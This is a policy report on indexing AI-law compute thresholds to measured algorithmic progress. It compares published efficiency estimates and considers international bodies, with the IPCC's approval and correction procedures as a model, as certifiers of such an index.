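# International scientific bodies as certifiers of AI progress measurements

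## Why a compute threshold needs an index, and what certifying one means

Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a higher level of ability each year. One remedy is to adjust the threshold by a published index of that progress, much as governments adjust pensions by an index of prices. Someone would have to maintain the index, and because developers sell the same models in many countries, there is a case for giving the job to an international body.

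Three existing bodies are natural candidates. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an organisation of mostly high-income countries that compiles comparable statistics and advises governments on policy. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) is a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, which independent experts write under a mandate from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) is a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 by resolution 79/325.

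### Training compute and the laws that count it

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts step by step while it runs the model on data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is easily confused with chip speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 processor, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would take about 53,000 such chips running for a week, or about a thousand running for a year.

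A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer. The EU's AI Act (text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under California's statute (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier model". Its developer must publish a transparency report when releasing it, and a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

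Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, because they cannot test a model before it exists, but its developer can estimate the compute before training begins. Compute also tracks capability fairly well, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing any trade secrets. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, followed by closer tests of the model. Even that use has a weakness, because regulators mostly rely on the figures developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that none has an independent technical mechanism for verifying reported compute.

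### How the index would move the threshold

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, due to better methods and data. It can also be measured as the gain in capability for the same compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates it both ways. The first measure is more convenient for a threshold because its result is in the units the law already uses.

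An efficiency index is a published series, set to 1 in a base year, that states how many times less training compute a given capability needs than it did then. If the capability took C(0) operations in the base year and takes C(t) now, the index is I(t) = C(0) / C(t). Suppose lawmakers set their original threshold T(0) at the compute which that capability then required. The amount that marks the same capability today is C(t), and substituting gives the indexing rule:

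T(t) = T(0) / I(t)

If the index reaches 3 after one year and 9 after two, a threshold of 10^25 falls to 3.3 × 10^24 and then to 1.1 × 10^24. At that pace, California's threshold would fall to the EU's current level in a little over two years.

Any error in the index carries over to the threshold, and errors in a yearly rate compound. If a custodian used a rate of 4 when the true rate was 3, after three years it would have divided the threshold by 64 instead of 27, leaving it at less than half its proper level. This is a concern because *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year.

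A compute threshold that nobody adjusts goes wrong in two ways. It misses models as capable as those the law originally targeted, because such models now take less compute to train. California's legislature anticipated this problem, acknowledging in its statute's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and call for further legislation. The threshold also covers more and more models, because developers spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

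Indexing fixes the first problem but worsens the second. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, or roughly tenfold if better algorithms are counted as extra compute. The gap between the leading models and an indexed threshold therefore grows roughly tenfold a year, and more models from other developers fall within it. Heim and Koessler note that these developers include startups and academics, for whom the duties are more burdensome, and that overseeing them all is costly. They also argue that the pace of algorithmic progress is only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, since society may learn to cope with a capability that once seemed alarming, or defenders may benefit from it more than attackers.

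I find these objections good ones against a rule that runs by itself with nobody in charge of it.

These objections are much weaker against the index itself, which would show lawmakers how much the relationship between compute and capability has changed and leave the decision to them. Whether the threshold should fall or rise also depends on the law's purpose. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability has to fall, while one meant to identify the current leading models has to rise with them. Heim and Koessler read the EU's Act in the second way. Indexing also could not continue indefinitely. *The Closing Window* supposes that a single consumer graphics chip could be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and in that case no threshold would be of much use.

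### Measuring, assessing, certifying, adopting

Four tasks are involved in turning a researcher's estimate into a number with legal force. Measuring means producing a value from data. Assessing means comparing the published measurements and judging how far to trust them. In certification, a recognised body formally states that a value was produced by an agreed method and may be relied on. Adoption is the separate legal act by which a government or treaty body gives a certified value legal force.

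In Britain, different groups measure, assess, certify and adopt consumer price indices. The Office for National Statistics measures by collecting prices and computing the indices. Outside economists assess them, as Paul Johnson did in 2015 when he reviewed the country's price statistics and advised the government to move away from the old Retail Prices Index. The regulatory arm of the UK Statistics Authority certifies a statistic by checking it against a code of practice and granting or withholding an official mark. Ministers and Parliament adopt an index when they decide that it will govern benefits or bonds. In 2013 the Authority withdrew its mark from the Retail Prices Index over a flaw in the formula. The statistics office went on publishing the index and the Treasury went on using it to pay holders of inflation-linked bonds, so a statistic can keep its legal force after losing its certification,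 and presumably the reverse can happen too.

Research groups such as Epoch AI measure algorithmic progress, but no institution certifies their measurements. In the Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) assessed some of the evidence and concluded that studies of language models suggest a roughly threefold gain each year but cannot rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. The European Commission and California's legislature would be responsible for adopting an index. Their laws provide for revising the thresholds but don't prescribe a formula.

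A good assessment would not be enough to fill this gap, because it can end in a range and a threshold needs one number. Somebody has to choose that number and take responsibility for it. Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP one year after the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP became the base. With an index of 2, the threshold is 5 × 10^24 and the run falls below it. With an index of 6, the threshold is 1.7 × 10^24 and the duties apply.

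A certifier can vouch that the index's value follows from a method everyone agreed on beforehand. It need not claim that the value is the true rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the measured gain depends strongly on the scale of compute and on the older algorithm chosen for comparison, so there may be no true rate.

### What an international custodian would have to supply

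The custodian of the index sets its method, publishes its values and corrects them. A national agency could do this and would probably start sooner. One argument for an international custodian is comparability, since two governments that start with the same compute threshold but divide it by different indices will treat the same model differently.

The other part of certification is independence from parties with a stake in the result. A developer just above the threshold gains from a low index, and developers supply much of the data. Governments with large AI companies at home have a similar interest, and there are few of them. The UN Panel's first report, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, locates 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known clusters in the United States and 15% in China. Other countries might reasonably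 hesitate to adopt an index from either. However, a body that answers to no single government also has no power to make a company disclose its records.

A certifier would first need a method, and the choices involved are less technical than they look. One is how to measure capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which tries to align the risk thresholds of three AI companies, recommends a test with several years of scores and room for scores to rise, and uses Epoch AI's composite of many benchmarks. Another is what to count as compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the first large run, because later fine-tuning usually added around 1%. That advice is now dated, since improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the first run, as Bengio and colleagues report. Both laws count the compute used in this later work, the EU's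 under *Recital 111* (AI Act Service Desk).

An index that covers different compute from the law would seriously distort the threshold. For example, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP of pre-training might now take 5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. An index based on pre-training alone would be 2, and the rule would halve the threshold, although the total compute that the law counts has not fallen.

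The next element is the value itself, a single dated figure, preferably published with its margin of error. The index also needs a schedule for updates. If it triples each year, a value one year old leaves the threshold three times too high, and Heim and Koessler thought regulators should examine the need for an update at least every couple of months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes an adjustment whenever a model reaches a given performance with less compute than the previous best. This keeps the threshold current but makes planning hard for developers, who want to know which duties will apply before they commit months of computing.

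Last, the custodian needs a procedure for corrections. Suppose it publishes an index of 3 and later finds that the index should have been 2.5. The threshold rises from 3.3 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^24, and a developer who trained a model at 3.6 × 10^24 has been subject to duties that should not have applied. If the published index had been too low, a model that should have been covered would have been exempt. The custodian has to say in advance whether corrections apply retroactively or only from the next update, and lawmakers have to accept that rule when they adopt the index.

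As far as is publicly known, nobody has asked the OECD, the Safety Report or the UN Panel to keep an index of this kind, though the evidence for this is limited. Bengio and colleagues describe their task as synthesising existing research, without policy recommendations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists thematic briefs and another annual report in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, but no index. The OECD's programme is much wider, so the claim is least certain for the OECD. On present evidence, international custody of such an index is only a proposal, but the need it would meet has some official recognition. Bengio and colleagues warn that regulators will have to consider frameworks that can adapt to rapid changes in the rate of progress, and the UN Panel's report calls the institutions needed for independent assessment of capabilities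 and risks "embryonic".

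## How algorithmic progress is estimated, and why the estimates disagree

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. They know when a model came out, how it scored on tests and roughly how much compute went into it. They work out how much of the improvement in scores the growth in compute explains, and treat the remainder as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to the way economists estimate productivity, as the part of growth that extra capital and labour do not explain. The remainder also includes the effects of anything the researchers measured badly or left out. Published rates range from about 1.6 to 60 times a year, partly because of these errors and omissions and partly because the studies address different questions.

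### Fitting a curve to published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from, about threefold a year. They gathered published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Earlier researchers had found that loss (L) falls in a regular way as a model gets more parameters (N) and more training text (D):

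L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and researchers fit the other constants to data. Ho and colleagues added time to the formula, assuming that each year's better methods have the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so adding the two growth rates gives the rate for compute. If better methods were equivalent to doubling parameters every 20 months and text every 15, they would be equivalent to doubling compute every 8.6 months.

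The real data gave 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. That is a factor of 2.7 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3, close to the twofold-to-sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

This result covers pre-training only, and it depends on two shaky assumptions. The first is that better methods help small and large models by the same factor. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their formula, and some in which the exponents α and β changed over time fitted almost as well as the version they chose, so they could not tell from their data whether this assumption holds.

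The other assumption is that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. If the developers with the best methods also spend the most on compute, the fit can easily attribute gains from compute to better methods, or the reverse. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho discusses this problem and calls a critique by Parker Whitfill potentially devastating. Under that critique, the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the published one. He also reports a wider interval from updated data, 1.5 to 64 times a year.

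### The Epoch Capabilities Index and saturation

Predicting Wikipedia text is very different from the abilities that worry lawmakers. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, are closer to those abilities, but most saturate quickly. Once the leading models get nearly everything right, a better model has little room to score higher. Few benchmarks remain useful long enough to show how far the compute needed for a given capability has fallen over several years.

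The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale to get round this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on what were then 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on one scale. Suppose model X scores 60% on an old benchmark and Y scores 95%, while on a newer one Y scores 10% and Z scores 50%. X and Z were never tested on the same benchmark, but Y's scores on both are enough to compare all three. The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero point or unit, so somebody has to choose them. Epoch's published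 scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*.

Stitching benchmarks together reduces the damage from saturation, but capability estimates are still less precise near the top of a benchmark. The slope of the S-curve at a score p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.02 at 98%. An error of one percentage point therefore moves the capability estimate about 13 times as far at 98% as at 50%. Scores also contain little information about how hard a new benchmark is when nearly every model fails it, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that its fit overstates the difficulty of the newest ones. Each refit with better models can then change scores that users of the index already rely on.

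A custodian would need a steady supply of harder benchmarks, and enough models tested on both the old and new ones. *From AGI to ASI* suggests private benchmarks as one way to deal with saturation. Keeping the questions private prevents developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking values based on those benchmarks.

Uneven coverage is another difficulty. According to a comment in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, leading models are evaluated first and smaller ones less consistently. An efficiency index needs the opposite priority, because small models show when an old capability can be achieved with less compute.

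A single scale also hides differences between abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. If a law covers one dangerous skill, progress in that skill may be faster or slower than progress on the composite scale.

### From capability scores to a rate

To get a rate of progress, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates capability to training compute F:

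C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires families of models that differ in compute but share methods and data. The main analysis uses only three such families, each with four models from Meta's Llama series. Their average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

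The estimate depends heavily on those twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family a rate of 20, and their confidence intervals together span 1 to 50. Other choices matter less. Following the models that use compute most efficiently, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to 9. Including distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, lowers it to 5.

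### Following the cheapest model

A more direct method is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this for models from 2023 to 2025. It comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from AI. The paper measures capability by score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At every fifth point on the index, it picks out each model that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line drawn through these models is the rate of progress.

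The slopes differ enormously between score levels. The compute needed to score 20 points, a level GPT-4 had reached, fell 8.6-fold a year. For 25 points it fell 210-fold, for 45 points almost 30,000-fold, and for 50 points about twofold. The median is 16-fold. An average that gives more weight to the levels the author trusted is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. The author expected a lower rate, 20-fold, for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

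Each line runs through only a handful of models, and selecting the model that used the least compute tends to select errors too. A model whose compute has been underestimated looks efficient and sets the trend. An early version of the analysis gave about 200 times a year because of a couple of wrong database entries. Models that used a lot of compute can also inflate the estimate when they start a line. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. Methods could hardly have improved that much in a week. Still, rerunning the analysis without Grok 3 and another suspect model left the median at 16 and lowered the weighted average only to 44.

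In the discussion below the post, one critic of the method agreed that threefold was too low for progress of this kind. Both then forecast how much less compute it would take in September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier. The author expected a 20-fold reduction and the critic about 13-fold. They disagreed much more about how to measure progress than about what they expected to see.

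MIRI's analysis concerns catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability after someone has first reached it. Latecomers know that the capability is achievable, and they can train on the outputs of the model that first achieved it. Frontier progress is how much further the leading models would get if methods improved but compute stayed the same. It depends on training runs that never took place, so researchers have to infer it from a formula like the two above.

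### Retraining old models

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher controls what changes. In an ablation, researchers remove one improvement from a modern model, train it again and measure how much more compute it needs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports ablations on small models. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes cut compute by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate gains. Including other researchers' estimates for data and a few further techniques brings the total to less than 100, while the curve fitted by Ho and colleagues implies about 22,000 for the same period.

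Most of the gap seems to come from scale. The experiments also compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023 training runs, these results imply that the switch to the first Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Other gains bring the total to a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 times a year, but at 10^16 FLOP the total is only about 20. On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from many inventions came from a few, whose benefits grew as developers spent more on compute.

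This is why the choice of an older algorithm for comparison matters so much. The same paper describes a hypothetical series of modern Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of a plain Transformer.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* supports the same conclusion. It reports a survey by a University of Chicago team that found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In Epoch AI's overview, Ho observes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale to which the paper extrapolates them. The EU's threshold is nearly 800 times the scale the paper uses for 2023.

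Better data may explain another large part of the measured progress. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), while allowing that new methods had recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest gave a 12-fold gain, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, the lowest estimate here.

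Patel and Han give reasons why their figure is low. Some techniques help only in large models, and the experiment left out synthetic data and text that experts write for training. The split between data and recipes might also differ in larger models, since small models gain more from careful filtering.

Estimates that agree may not measure the same thing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of a given benchmark score has fallen about threefold a year for openly available models. This is close to the rate for training, and the paper treats the two as measurements of one thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* replies that the price of answers has fallen mostly because of distillation, and that the match with the training figure is a coincidence. The second reading is more persuasive because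 a developer can make answers cheaper without making training cheaper, by training one very large model, distilling it into a small one, and serving the small one.

### What a custodian would have to fix

Some of the disagreement would disappear if everyone measured the same thing. The custodian's method has to define what to measure, starting with the capability. For the EU's law, the natural choice is whatever a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could do in the base year, but somebody has to turn that into a score, and in MIRI's data, moving the level from 20 points to 25 changed the rate from 8.6 to 210. The scale also has to stay the same over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* treats changes in its index's mix of tests as expected and acceptable, but a custodian could allow them only if it rescored the old models each time.

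Catch-up progress is the better measure for a legal threshold that marks a fixed capability. The threshold's custodian needs to know how little compute can now produce what once took 10^25 FLOP, including with any help developers get from existing models. Frontier progress is more useful for forecasting how good the leading models will become. A custodian who adopted the estimate of 3 or 6 would be using a method that measures progress closer to the frontier than the law requires.

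The result also depends on whose efficiency the index follows. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a 7.5-fold gain over its study period to methods that all developers share, and finds gaps between developers of up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability. If efficiency triples each year, a 61-fold gap equals almost four years of progress. If the index follows the most efficient developer, the threshold also covers weaker models from everyone else. If it follows a typical developer, the most efficient one can reach the regulated capability while staying below the threshold.

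Because gains grow with scale, the method needs a reference scale and a reference recipe. For an EU index, these would be 10^25 FLOP and the methods of the base year. Nobody can afford to repeat runs of that size every few months, so a custodian would have to extrapolate from smaller runs or use developers' records.

Better data counts as algorithmic progress under the definition used so far, although a developer without access to that data can't cut its compute by the same amount. Distillation is harder to deal with because the result depends on whether the teacher model's compute is counted. Epoch AI's overview gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took 3% as much compute to train. If the custodian counts only the small model's compute, the index jumps about thirtyfold, and so does the duty on a developer with no teacher model to distill.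 Counting the teacher's compute as well removes most of the gain. Here too, the index has to count the same compute as the law does.

Finally, models can now use extra compute while they answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the change to such reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though their answers cost much more to produce. In its analysis, MIRI scored each model at its highest setting, arguing that cost hardly matters to a criminal who can get a working cyberattack for about $24. That may be right for some threats, but in an index it means that part of the measured saving in training compute has only shifted to compute used in answering. Fixing the amount of compute allowed per question would separate the two effects.

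### What the choice does to a threshold

This is where a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would stand after two years at each of the rates above:

| Estimate | What it rests on | Rate per year | Threshold after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models retrained, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Retraining and extrapolation, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
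| Ho and colleagues | Curve fitted to 231 models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Stitched benchmarks | 6 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, median | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, weighted | The same data | 60 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

At threefold a year, a developer would need about 5,800 of the A100 chips described earlier, running for a week, to reach the threshold. At sixtyfold, 15 chips would be enough, and the law would cover a well-equipped university department. In Epoch AI's overview, Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he warns that this guess might change from day to day.

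Even a correct value goes out of date. If the index grows by a factor of g each year, a value L years old leaves the threshold too high by a factor of g^L. Threefold annual growth produces the threefold error after one year described earlier, and sixfold growth produces an error of about 15-fold after 18 months. A delay that long is plausible. If the newest data are six months old on publication and the value stays in force for a year, the error at sixfold growth rises from 2.4-fold to about 15-fold over that year. Keeping the error below twofold would require a total delay of less than five months at sixfold growth, or less than eight months at threefold growth.

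A custodian could reduce the error by projecting the index forward between updates. If it assumes threefold annual growth and the actual rate is sixfold, the threshold after 18 months is too high by a factor of 2.8, compared with 15 without any adjustment. But if growth is slower than projected, duties fall on developers who should have been exempt.

The rate of progress also changes over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the leading models' capability began to rise almost twice as fast in about April 2024. In simulations, its method usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the rate had not changed. A custodian could therefore use the method to decide when to look more closely, but should not move a threshold based on its results.

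### One value or a range

With so much uncertainty, a certified range seems more honest than a single number. A useful range has to come from one method with its conventions fixed, and it should include errors in the compute figures as well as the scatter of the data. The spread from 3 to 60 in the literature would be a poor range to certify because it mixes estimates of different quantities, combining pre-training with later training, frontier with catch-up progress, and small models with large ones.

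A law could use such a range by attaching different duties to its two ends. In the earlier example, an index of 2 or 6 after one year put the threshold at 5 × 10^24 or 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer whose training run exceeded the higher threshold would have the full duties. A developer whose run fell between the two would only have to report it and test the model, and the test result would determine whether the remaining duties applied. This would focus the regulator's effort on the models for which compute is least informative, and a developer just over a threshold would have less reason to dispute small differences in the index.

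The scheme breaks down if the custodian keeps multiplying by an uncertain rate. The upper figure is three times the lower one after the first year, nine times after the second and 27 times after the third, by which point most sizeable developers would fall between the two. The custodian can avoid this by measuring the level again at each update. If it can estimate the compute needed to reach the reference capability today to within a factor of two either way, the range is fourfold in the fifth year as in the first, and nobody needs to know the annual rate. But somebody would have to keep training and testing models at an old level of capability, and researchers have little reason to do that unless a public body pays for it.

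The full duties must still start at a single threshold. Where to set it within the range depends on whether it is worse to miss a dangerous model or to burden a harmless one. The custodian can certify a central value with its range and leave the choice of threshold to the government that adopts the index.

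## How the IPCC turns scientific findings into text that governments accept

A certified value would be of little use if governments refused to recognise it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has dealt with this problem since 1988, when the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme founded it to assess research on climate change. It does no original research. Scientists write its reports, and delegates from its member governments go through the summaries line by line before publication. Governments widely recognise the resulting findings, but the method is slow, and since 2024 member governments have been unable to agree even on when the next reports should appear.

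### From outline to final draft

The IPCC (2013) sets out its procedure in Appendix A to its governing principles. A report begins with a scoping meeting, at which invited experts draft an outline. The Panel, in which all member governments meet, then decides whether to prepare the report and settles its scope, outline, schedule and budget.

Governments influence a report well before there is text to approve. In February 2025, at a session in Hangzhou, China, they agreed on the outlines for the three main volumes of the next assessment. Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the IPCC, wrote afterwards that delegates had questioned, replaced or deleted terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" in the working documents, according to Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025).

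Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. Each working group's Bureau, made up of its elected officers, chooses among the nominees and must report to the Panel on how it chose them. The Bureau looks for a range of scientific views and regions, and each author team should include at least one person, and normally two or more, from developing countries.

The authors work from published research, preferably peer-reviewed. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks, and governments and experts then review a second draft for at least eight more. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who did not write it, to check that the authors have dealt properly with the comments. The authors must describe a minority view if it has significant scientific support. After the Panel accepts the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors'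 replies, so anyone can find out who asked for a change and why the authors agreed or refused.

### Likelihood and confidence

Authors also have to use calibrated language, or words with fixed meanings, to state how sure they are. The likelihood scale expresses probability, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and reflects how strong the evidence is and how much the studies agree.

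The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science gave both likelihood and confidence ratings for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, stated with high confidence. The very likely range was 2 to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper end, because the evidence against very high values was weaker.

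Estimates of algorithmic progress could use the same separation. Ho and colleagues assumed their formula was correct when they gave an interval for their rate, and Parker Whitfill's critique is of that formula. On the IPCC's scales, one could report the interval unchanged and rate confidence in it as low. Without that rating, a regulator would have no way of knowing that the interval is less reliable than it looks.

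### Approval, adoption and acceptance

The IPCC gives its documents different degrees of endorsement, depending on how closely governments have gone through them:

| Document | Endorsement | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for Policymakers | Approval | Discuss and agree every line |
| Longer part of the Synthesis Report; overview chapters of Methodology Reports | Adoption | Endorse the text section by section |
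| Full reports, with all their chapters | Acceptance | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line |
| Technical Papers | None of these | Comment on drafts, which the authors finish in consultation with the Bureau |

All three terms in the table are forms of certification. Elsewhere in this report, "adoption" means giving a number legal force, but the IPCC does not use the word that way. A figure that appears only in a chapter has been accepted but not approved, even if governments later write it into law, as they have with global warming potentials (the factors that convert other greenhouse gases into amounts of carbon dioxide).

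Governments review the Summary for Policymakers most closely because most readers read only this part of the report. They submit another round of written comments on its final draft. Delegates then meet to go through it line by line, consulting the chapter authors to keep it consistent with the findings in the main report. For the Synthesis Report, which combines the volumes, the procedures allow five to seven working days to review a summary of 5 to 10 pages and a longer text of 30 to 50 pages.

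After governments have accepted the chapters, authors may still change them to match the approved summary, provided they list the changes in writing. This prevents contradictions between the two, but it means that a plenary of governments can affect the wording of the scientific chapters.

A single objection does not formally block a report. Under the IPCC's principles (IPCC, 2013), delegates must make every effort to reach consensus. If they cannot agree on a report, the dissenting views are explained and, on request, recorded. Procedural disputes fall under the WMO's general regulations, which allow votes. In practice, governments have spent years seeking consensus when they could have voted.

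### What line-by-line approval changes

Much of what is known about these closed meetings comes from journalists and from authors who took part. In The Conversation's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC*, a scholar who has studied the body for 15 years describes how scientists and delegates clashed openly and whole sections disappeared from summaries.

The best-known case is the 2014 summary by Working Group III, which covers ways of cutting emissions. At the approval meeting in Berlin, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by national income. The groupings were relevant to a long-running dispute in climate negotiations over which countries should do more. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that delegates had deleted most of the summary's text on international cooperation because each passage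 made some government uncomfortable.

The published summary kept the global totals. It gave emissions of 49 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2010 and reported that they had grown faster in the preceding decade than in the three decades before it. The deleted figures, which sorted countries into groups, remained in the full report, where fewer people would see them. The damage in this case was therefore mostly omission. One case can't establish a rule, but this is what one would expect if delegates object to a number because of what it implies for their own country.

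An efficiency index would have very uneven effects, even though it is a single global figure and so may seem to fall on the safe side of that line. A delegate whose country has several developers just below the threshold would know exactly how the value affected them. Delegates can make a sentence vaguer until everyone accepts it, but they have less room to do this with an index value. They could only widen the range, move the central figure or leave it out, and any of these would make the certificate worse.

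Defenders of the process reply that it is worth the time because, once governments have accepted the reports, they all recognise the findings as a factual basis, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026) puts it. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) attributes the reports' influence to the combination of hundreds of expert authors and approval by every member state. The findings contributed to the 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C, and international courts have cited them.

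Approving a text does not oblige governments to act on it. In 2018 the IPCC published a special report on warming of 1.5°C, which governments had approved. At the UN climate summit a few months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait prevented official recognition of the report. According to The Conversation, they worried that their approval would look like an endorsement of the 1.5°C goal. The reply to the charge of dilution is therefore only half right. A government would be embarrassed to call a finding false after approving it, but it can easily refuse to use the finding, and an index needs governments to use it.

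### Correcting a published report

The IPCC's rules on mistakes stem from an error in its 2007 assessment, which wrongly stated that the Himalayan glaciers would melt by 2035. In March 2010, after the error became a public controversy, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, which the world's science academies had set up to advise international bodies, for an independent review. The Council made its recommendations that August, and the IPCC finished putting them into effect in June 2012 (IPCC 2012).

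The review, as quoted in the Pembina Institute's *External review affirms quality of UN-backed climate research, suggests changes*, found that the process had been "successful overall" but needed significant improvements. In response, the IPCC tightened its rules on sources and on the work of review editors. In 2011 it also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that requires authors, officers and technical staff to disclose anything that could lead a reasonable person to doubt their objectivity.

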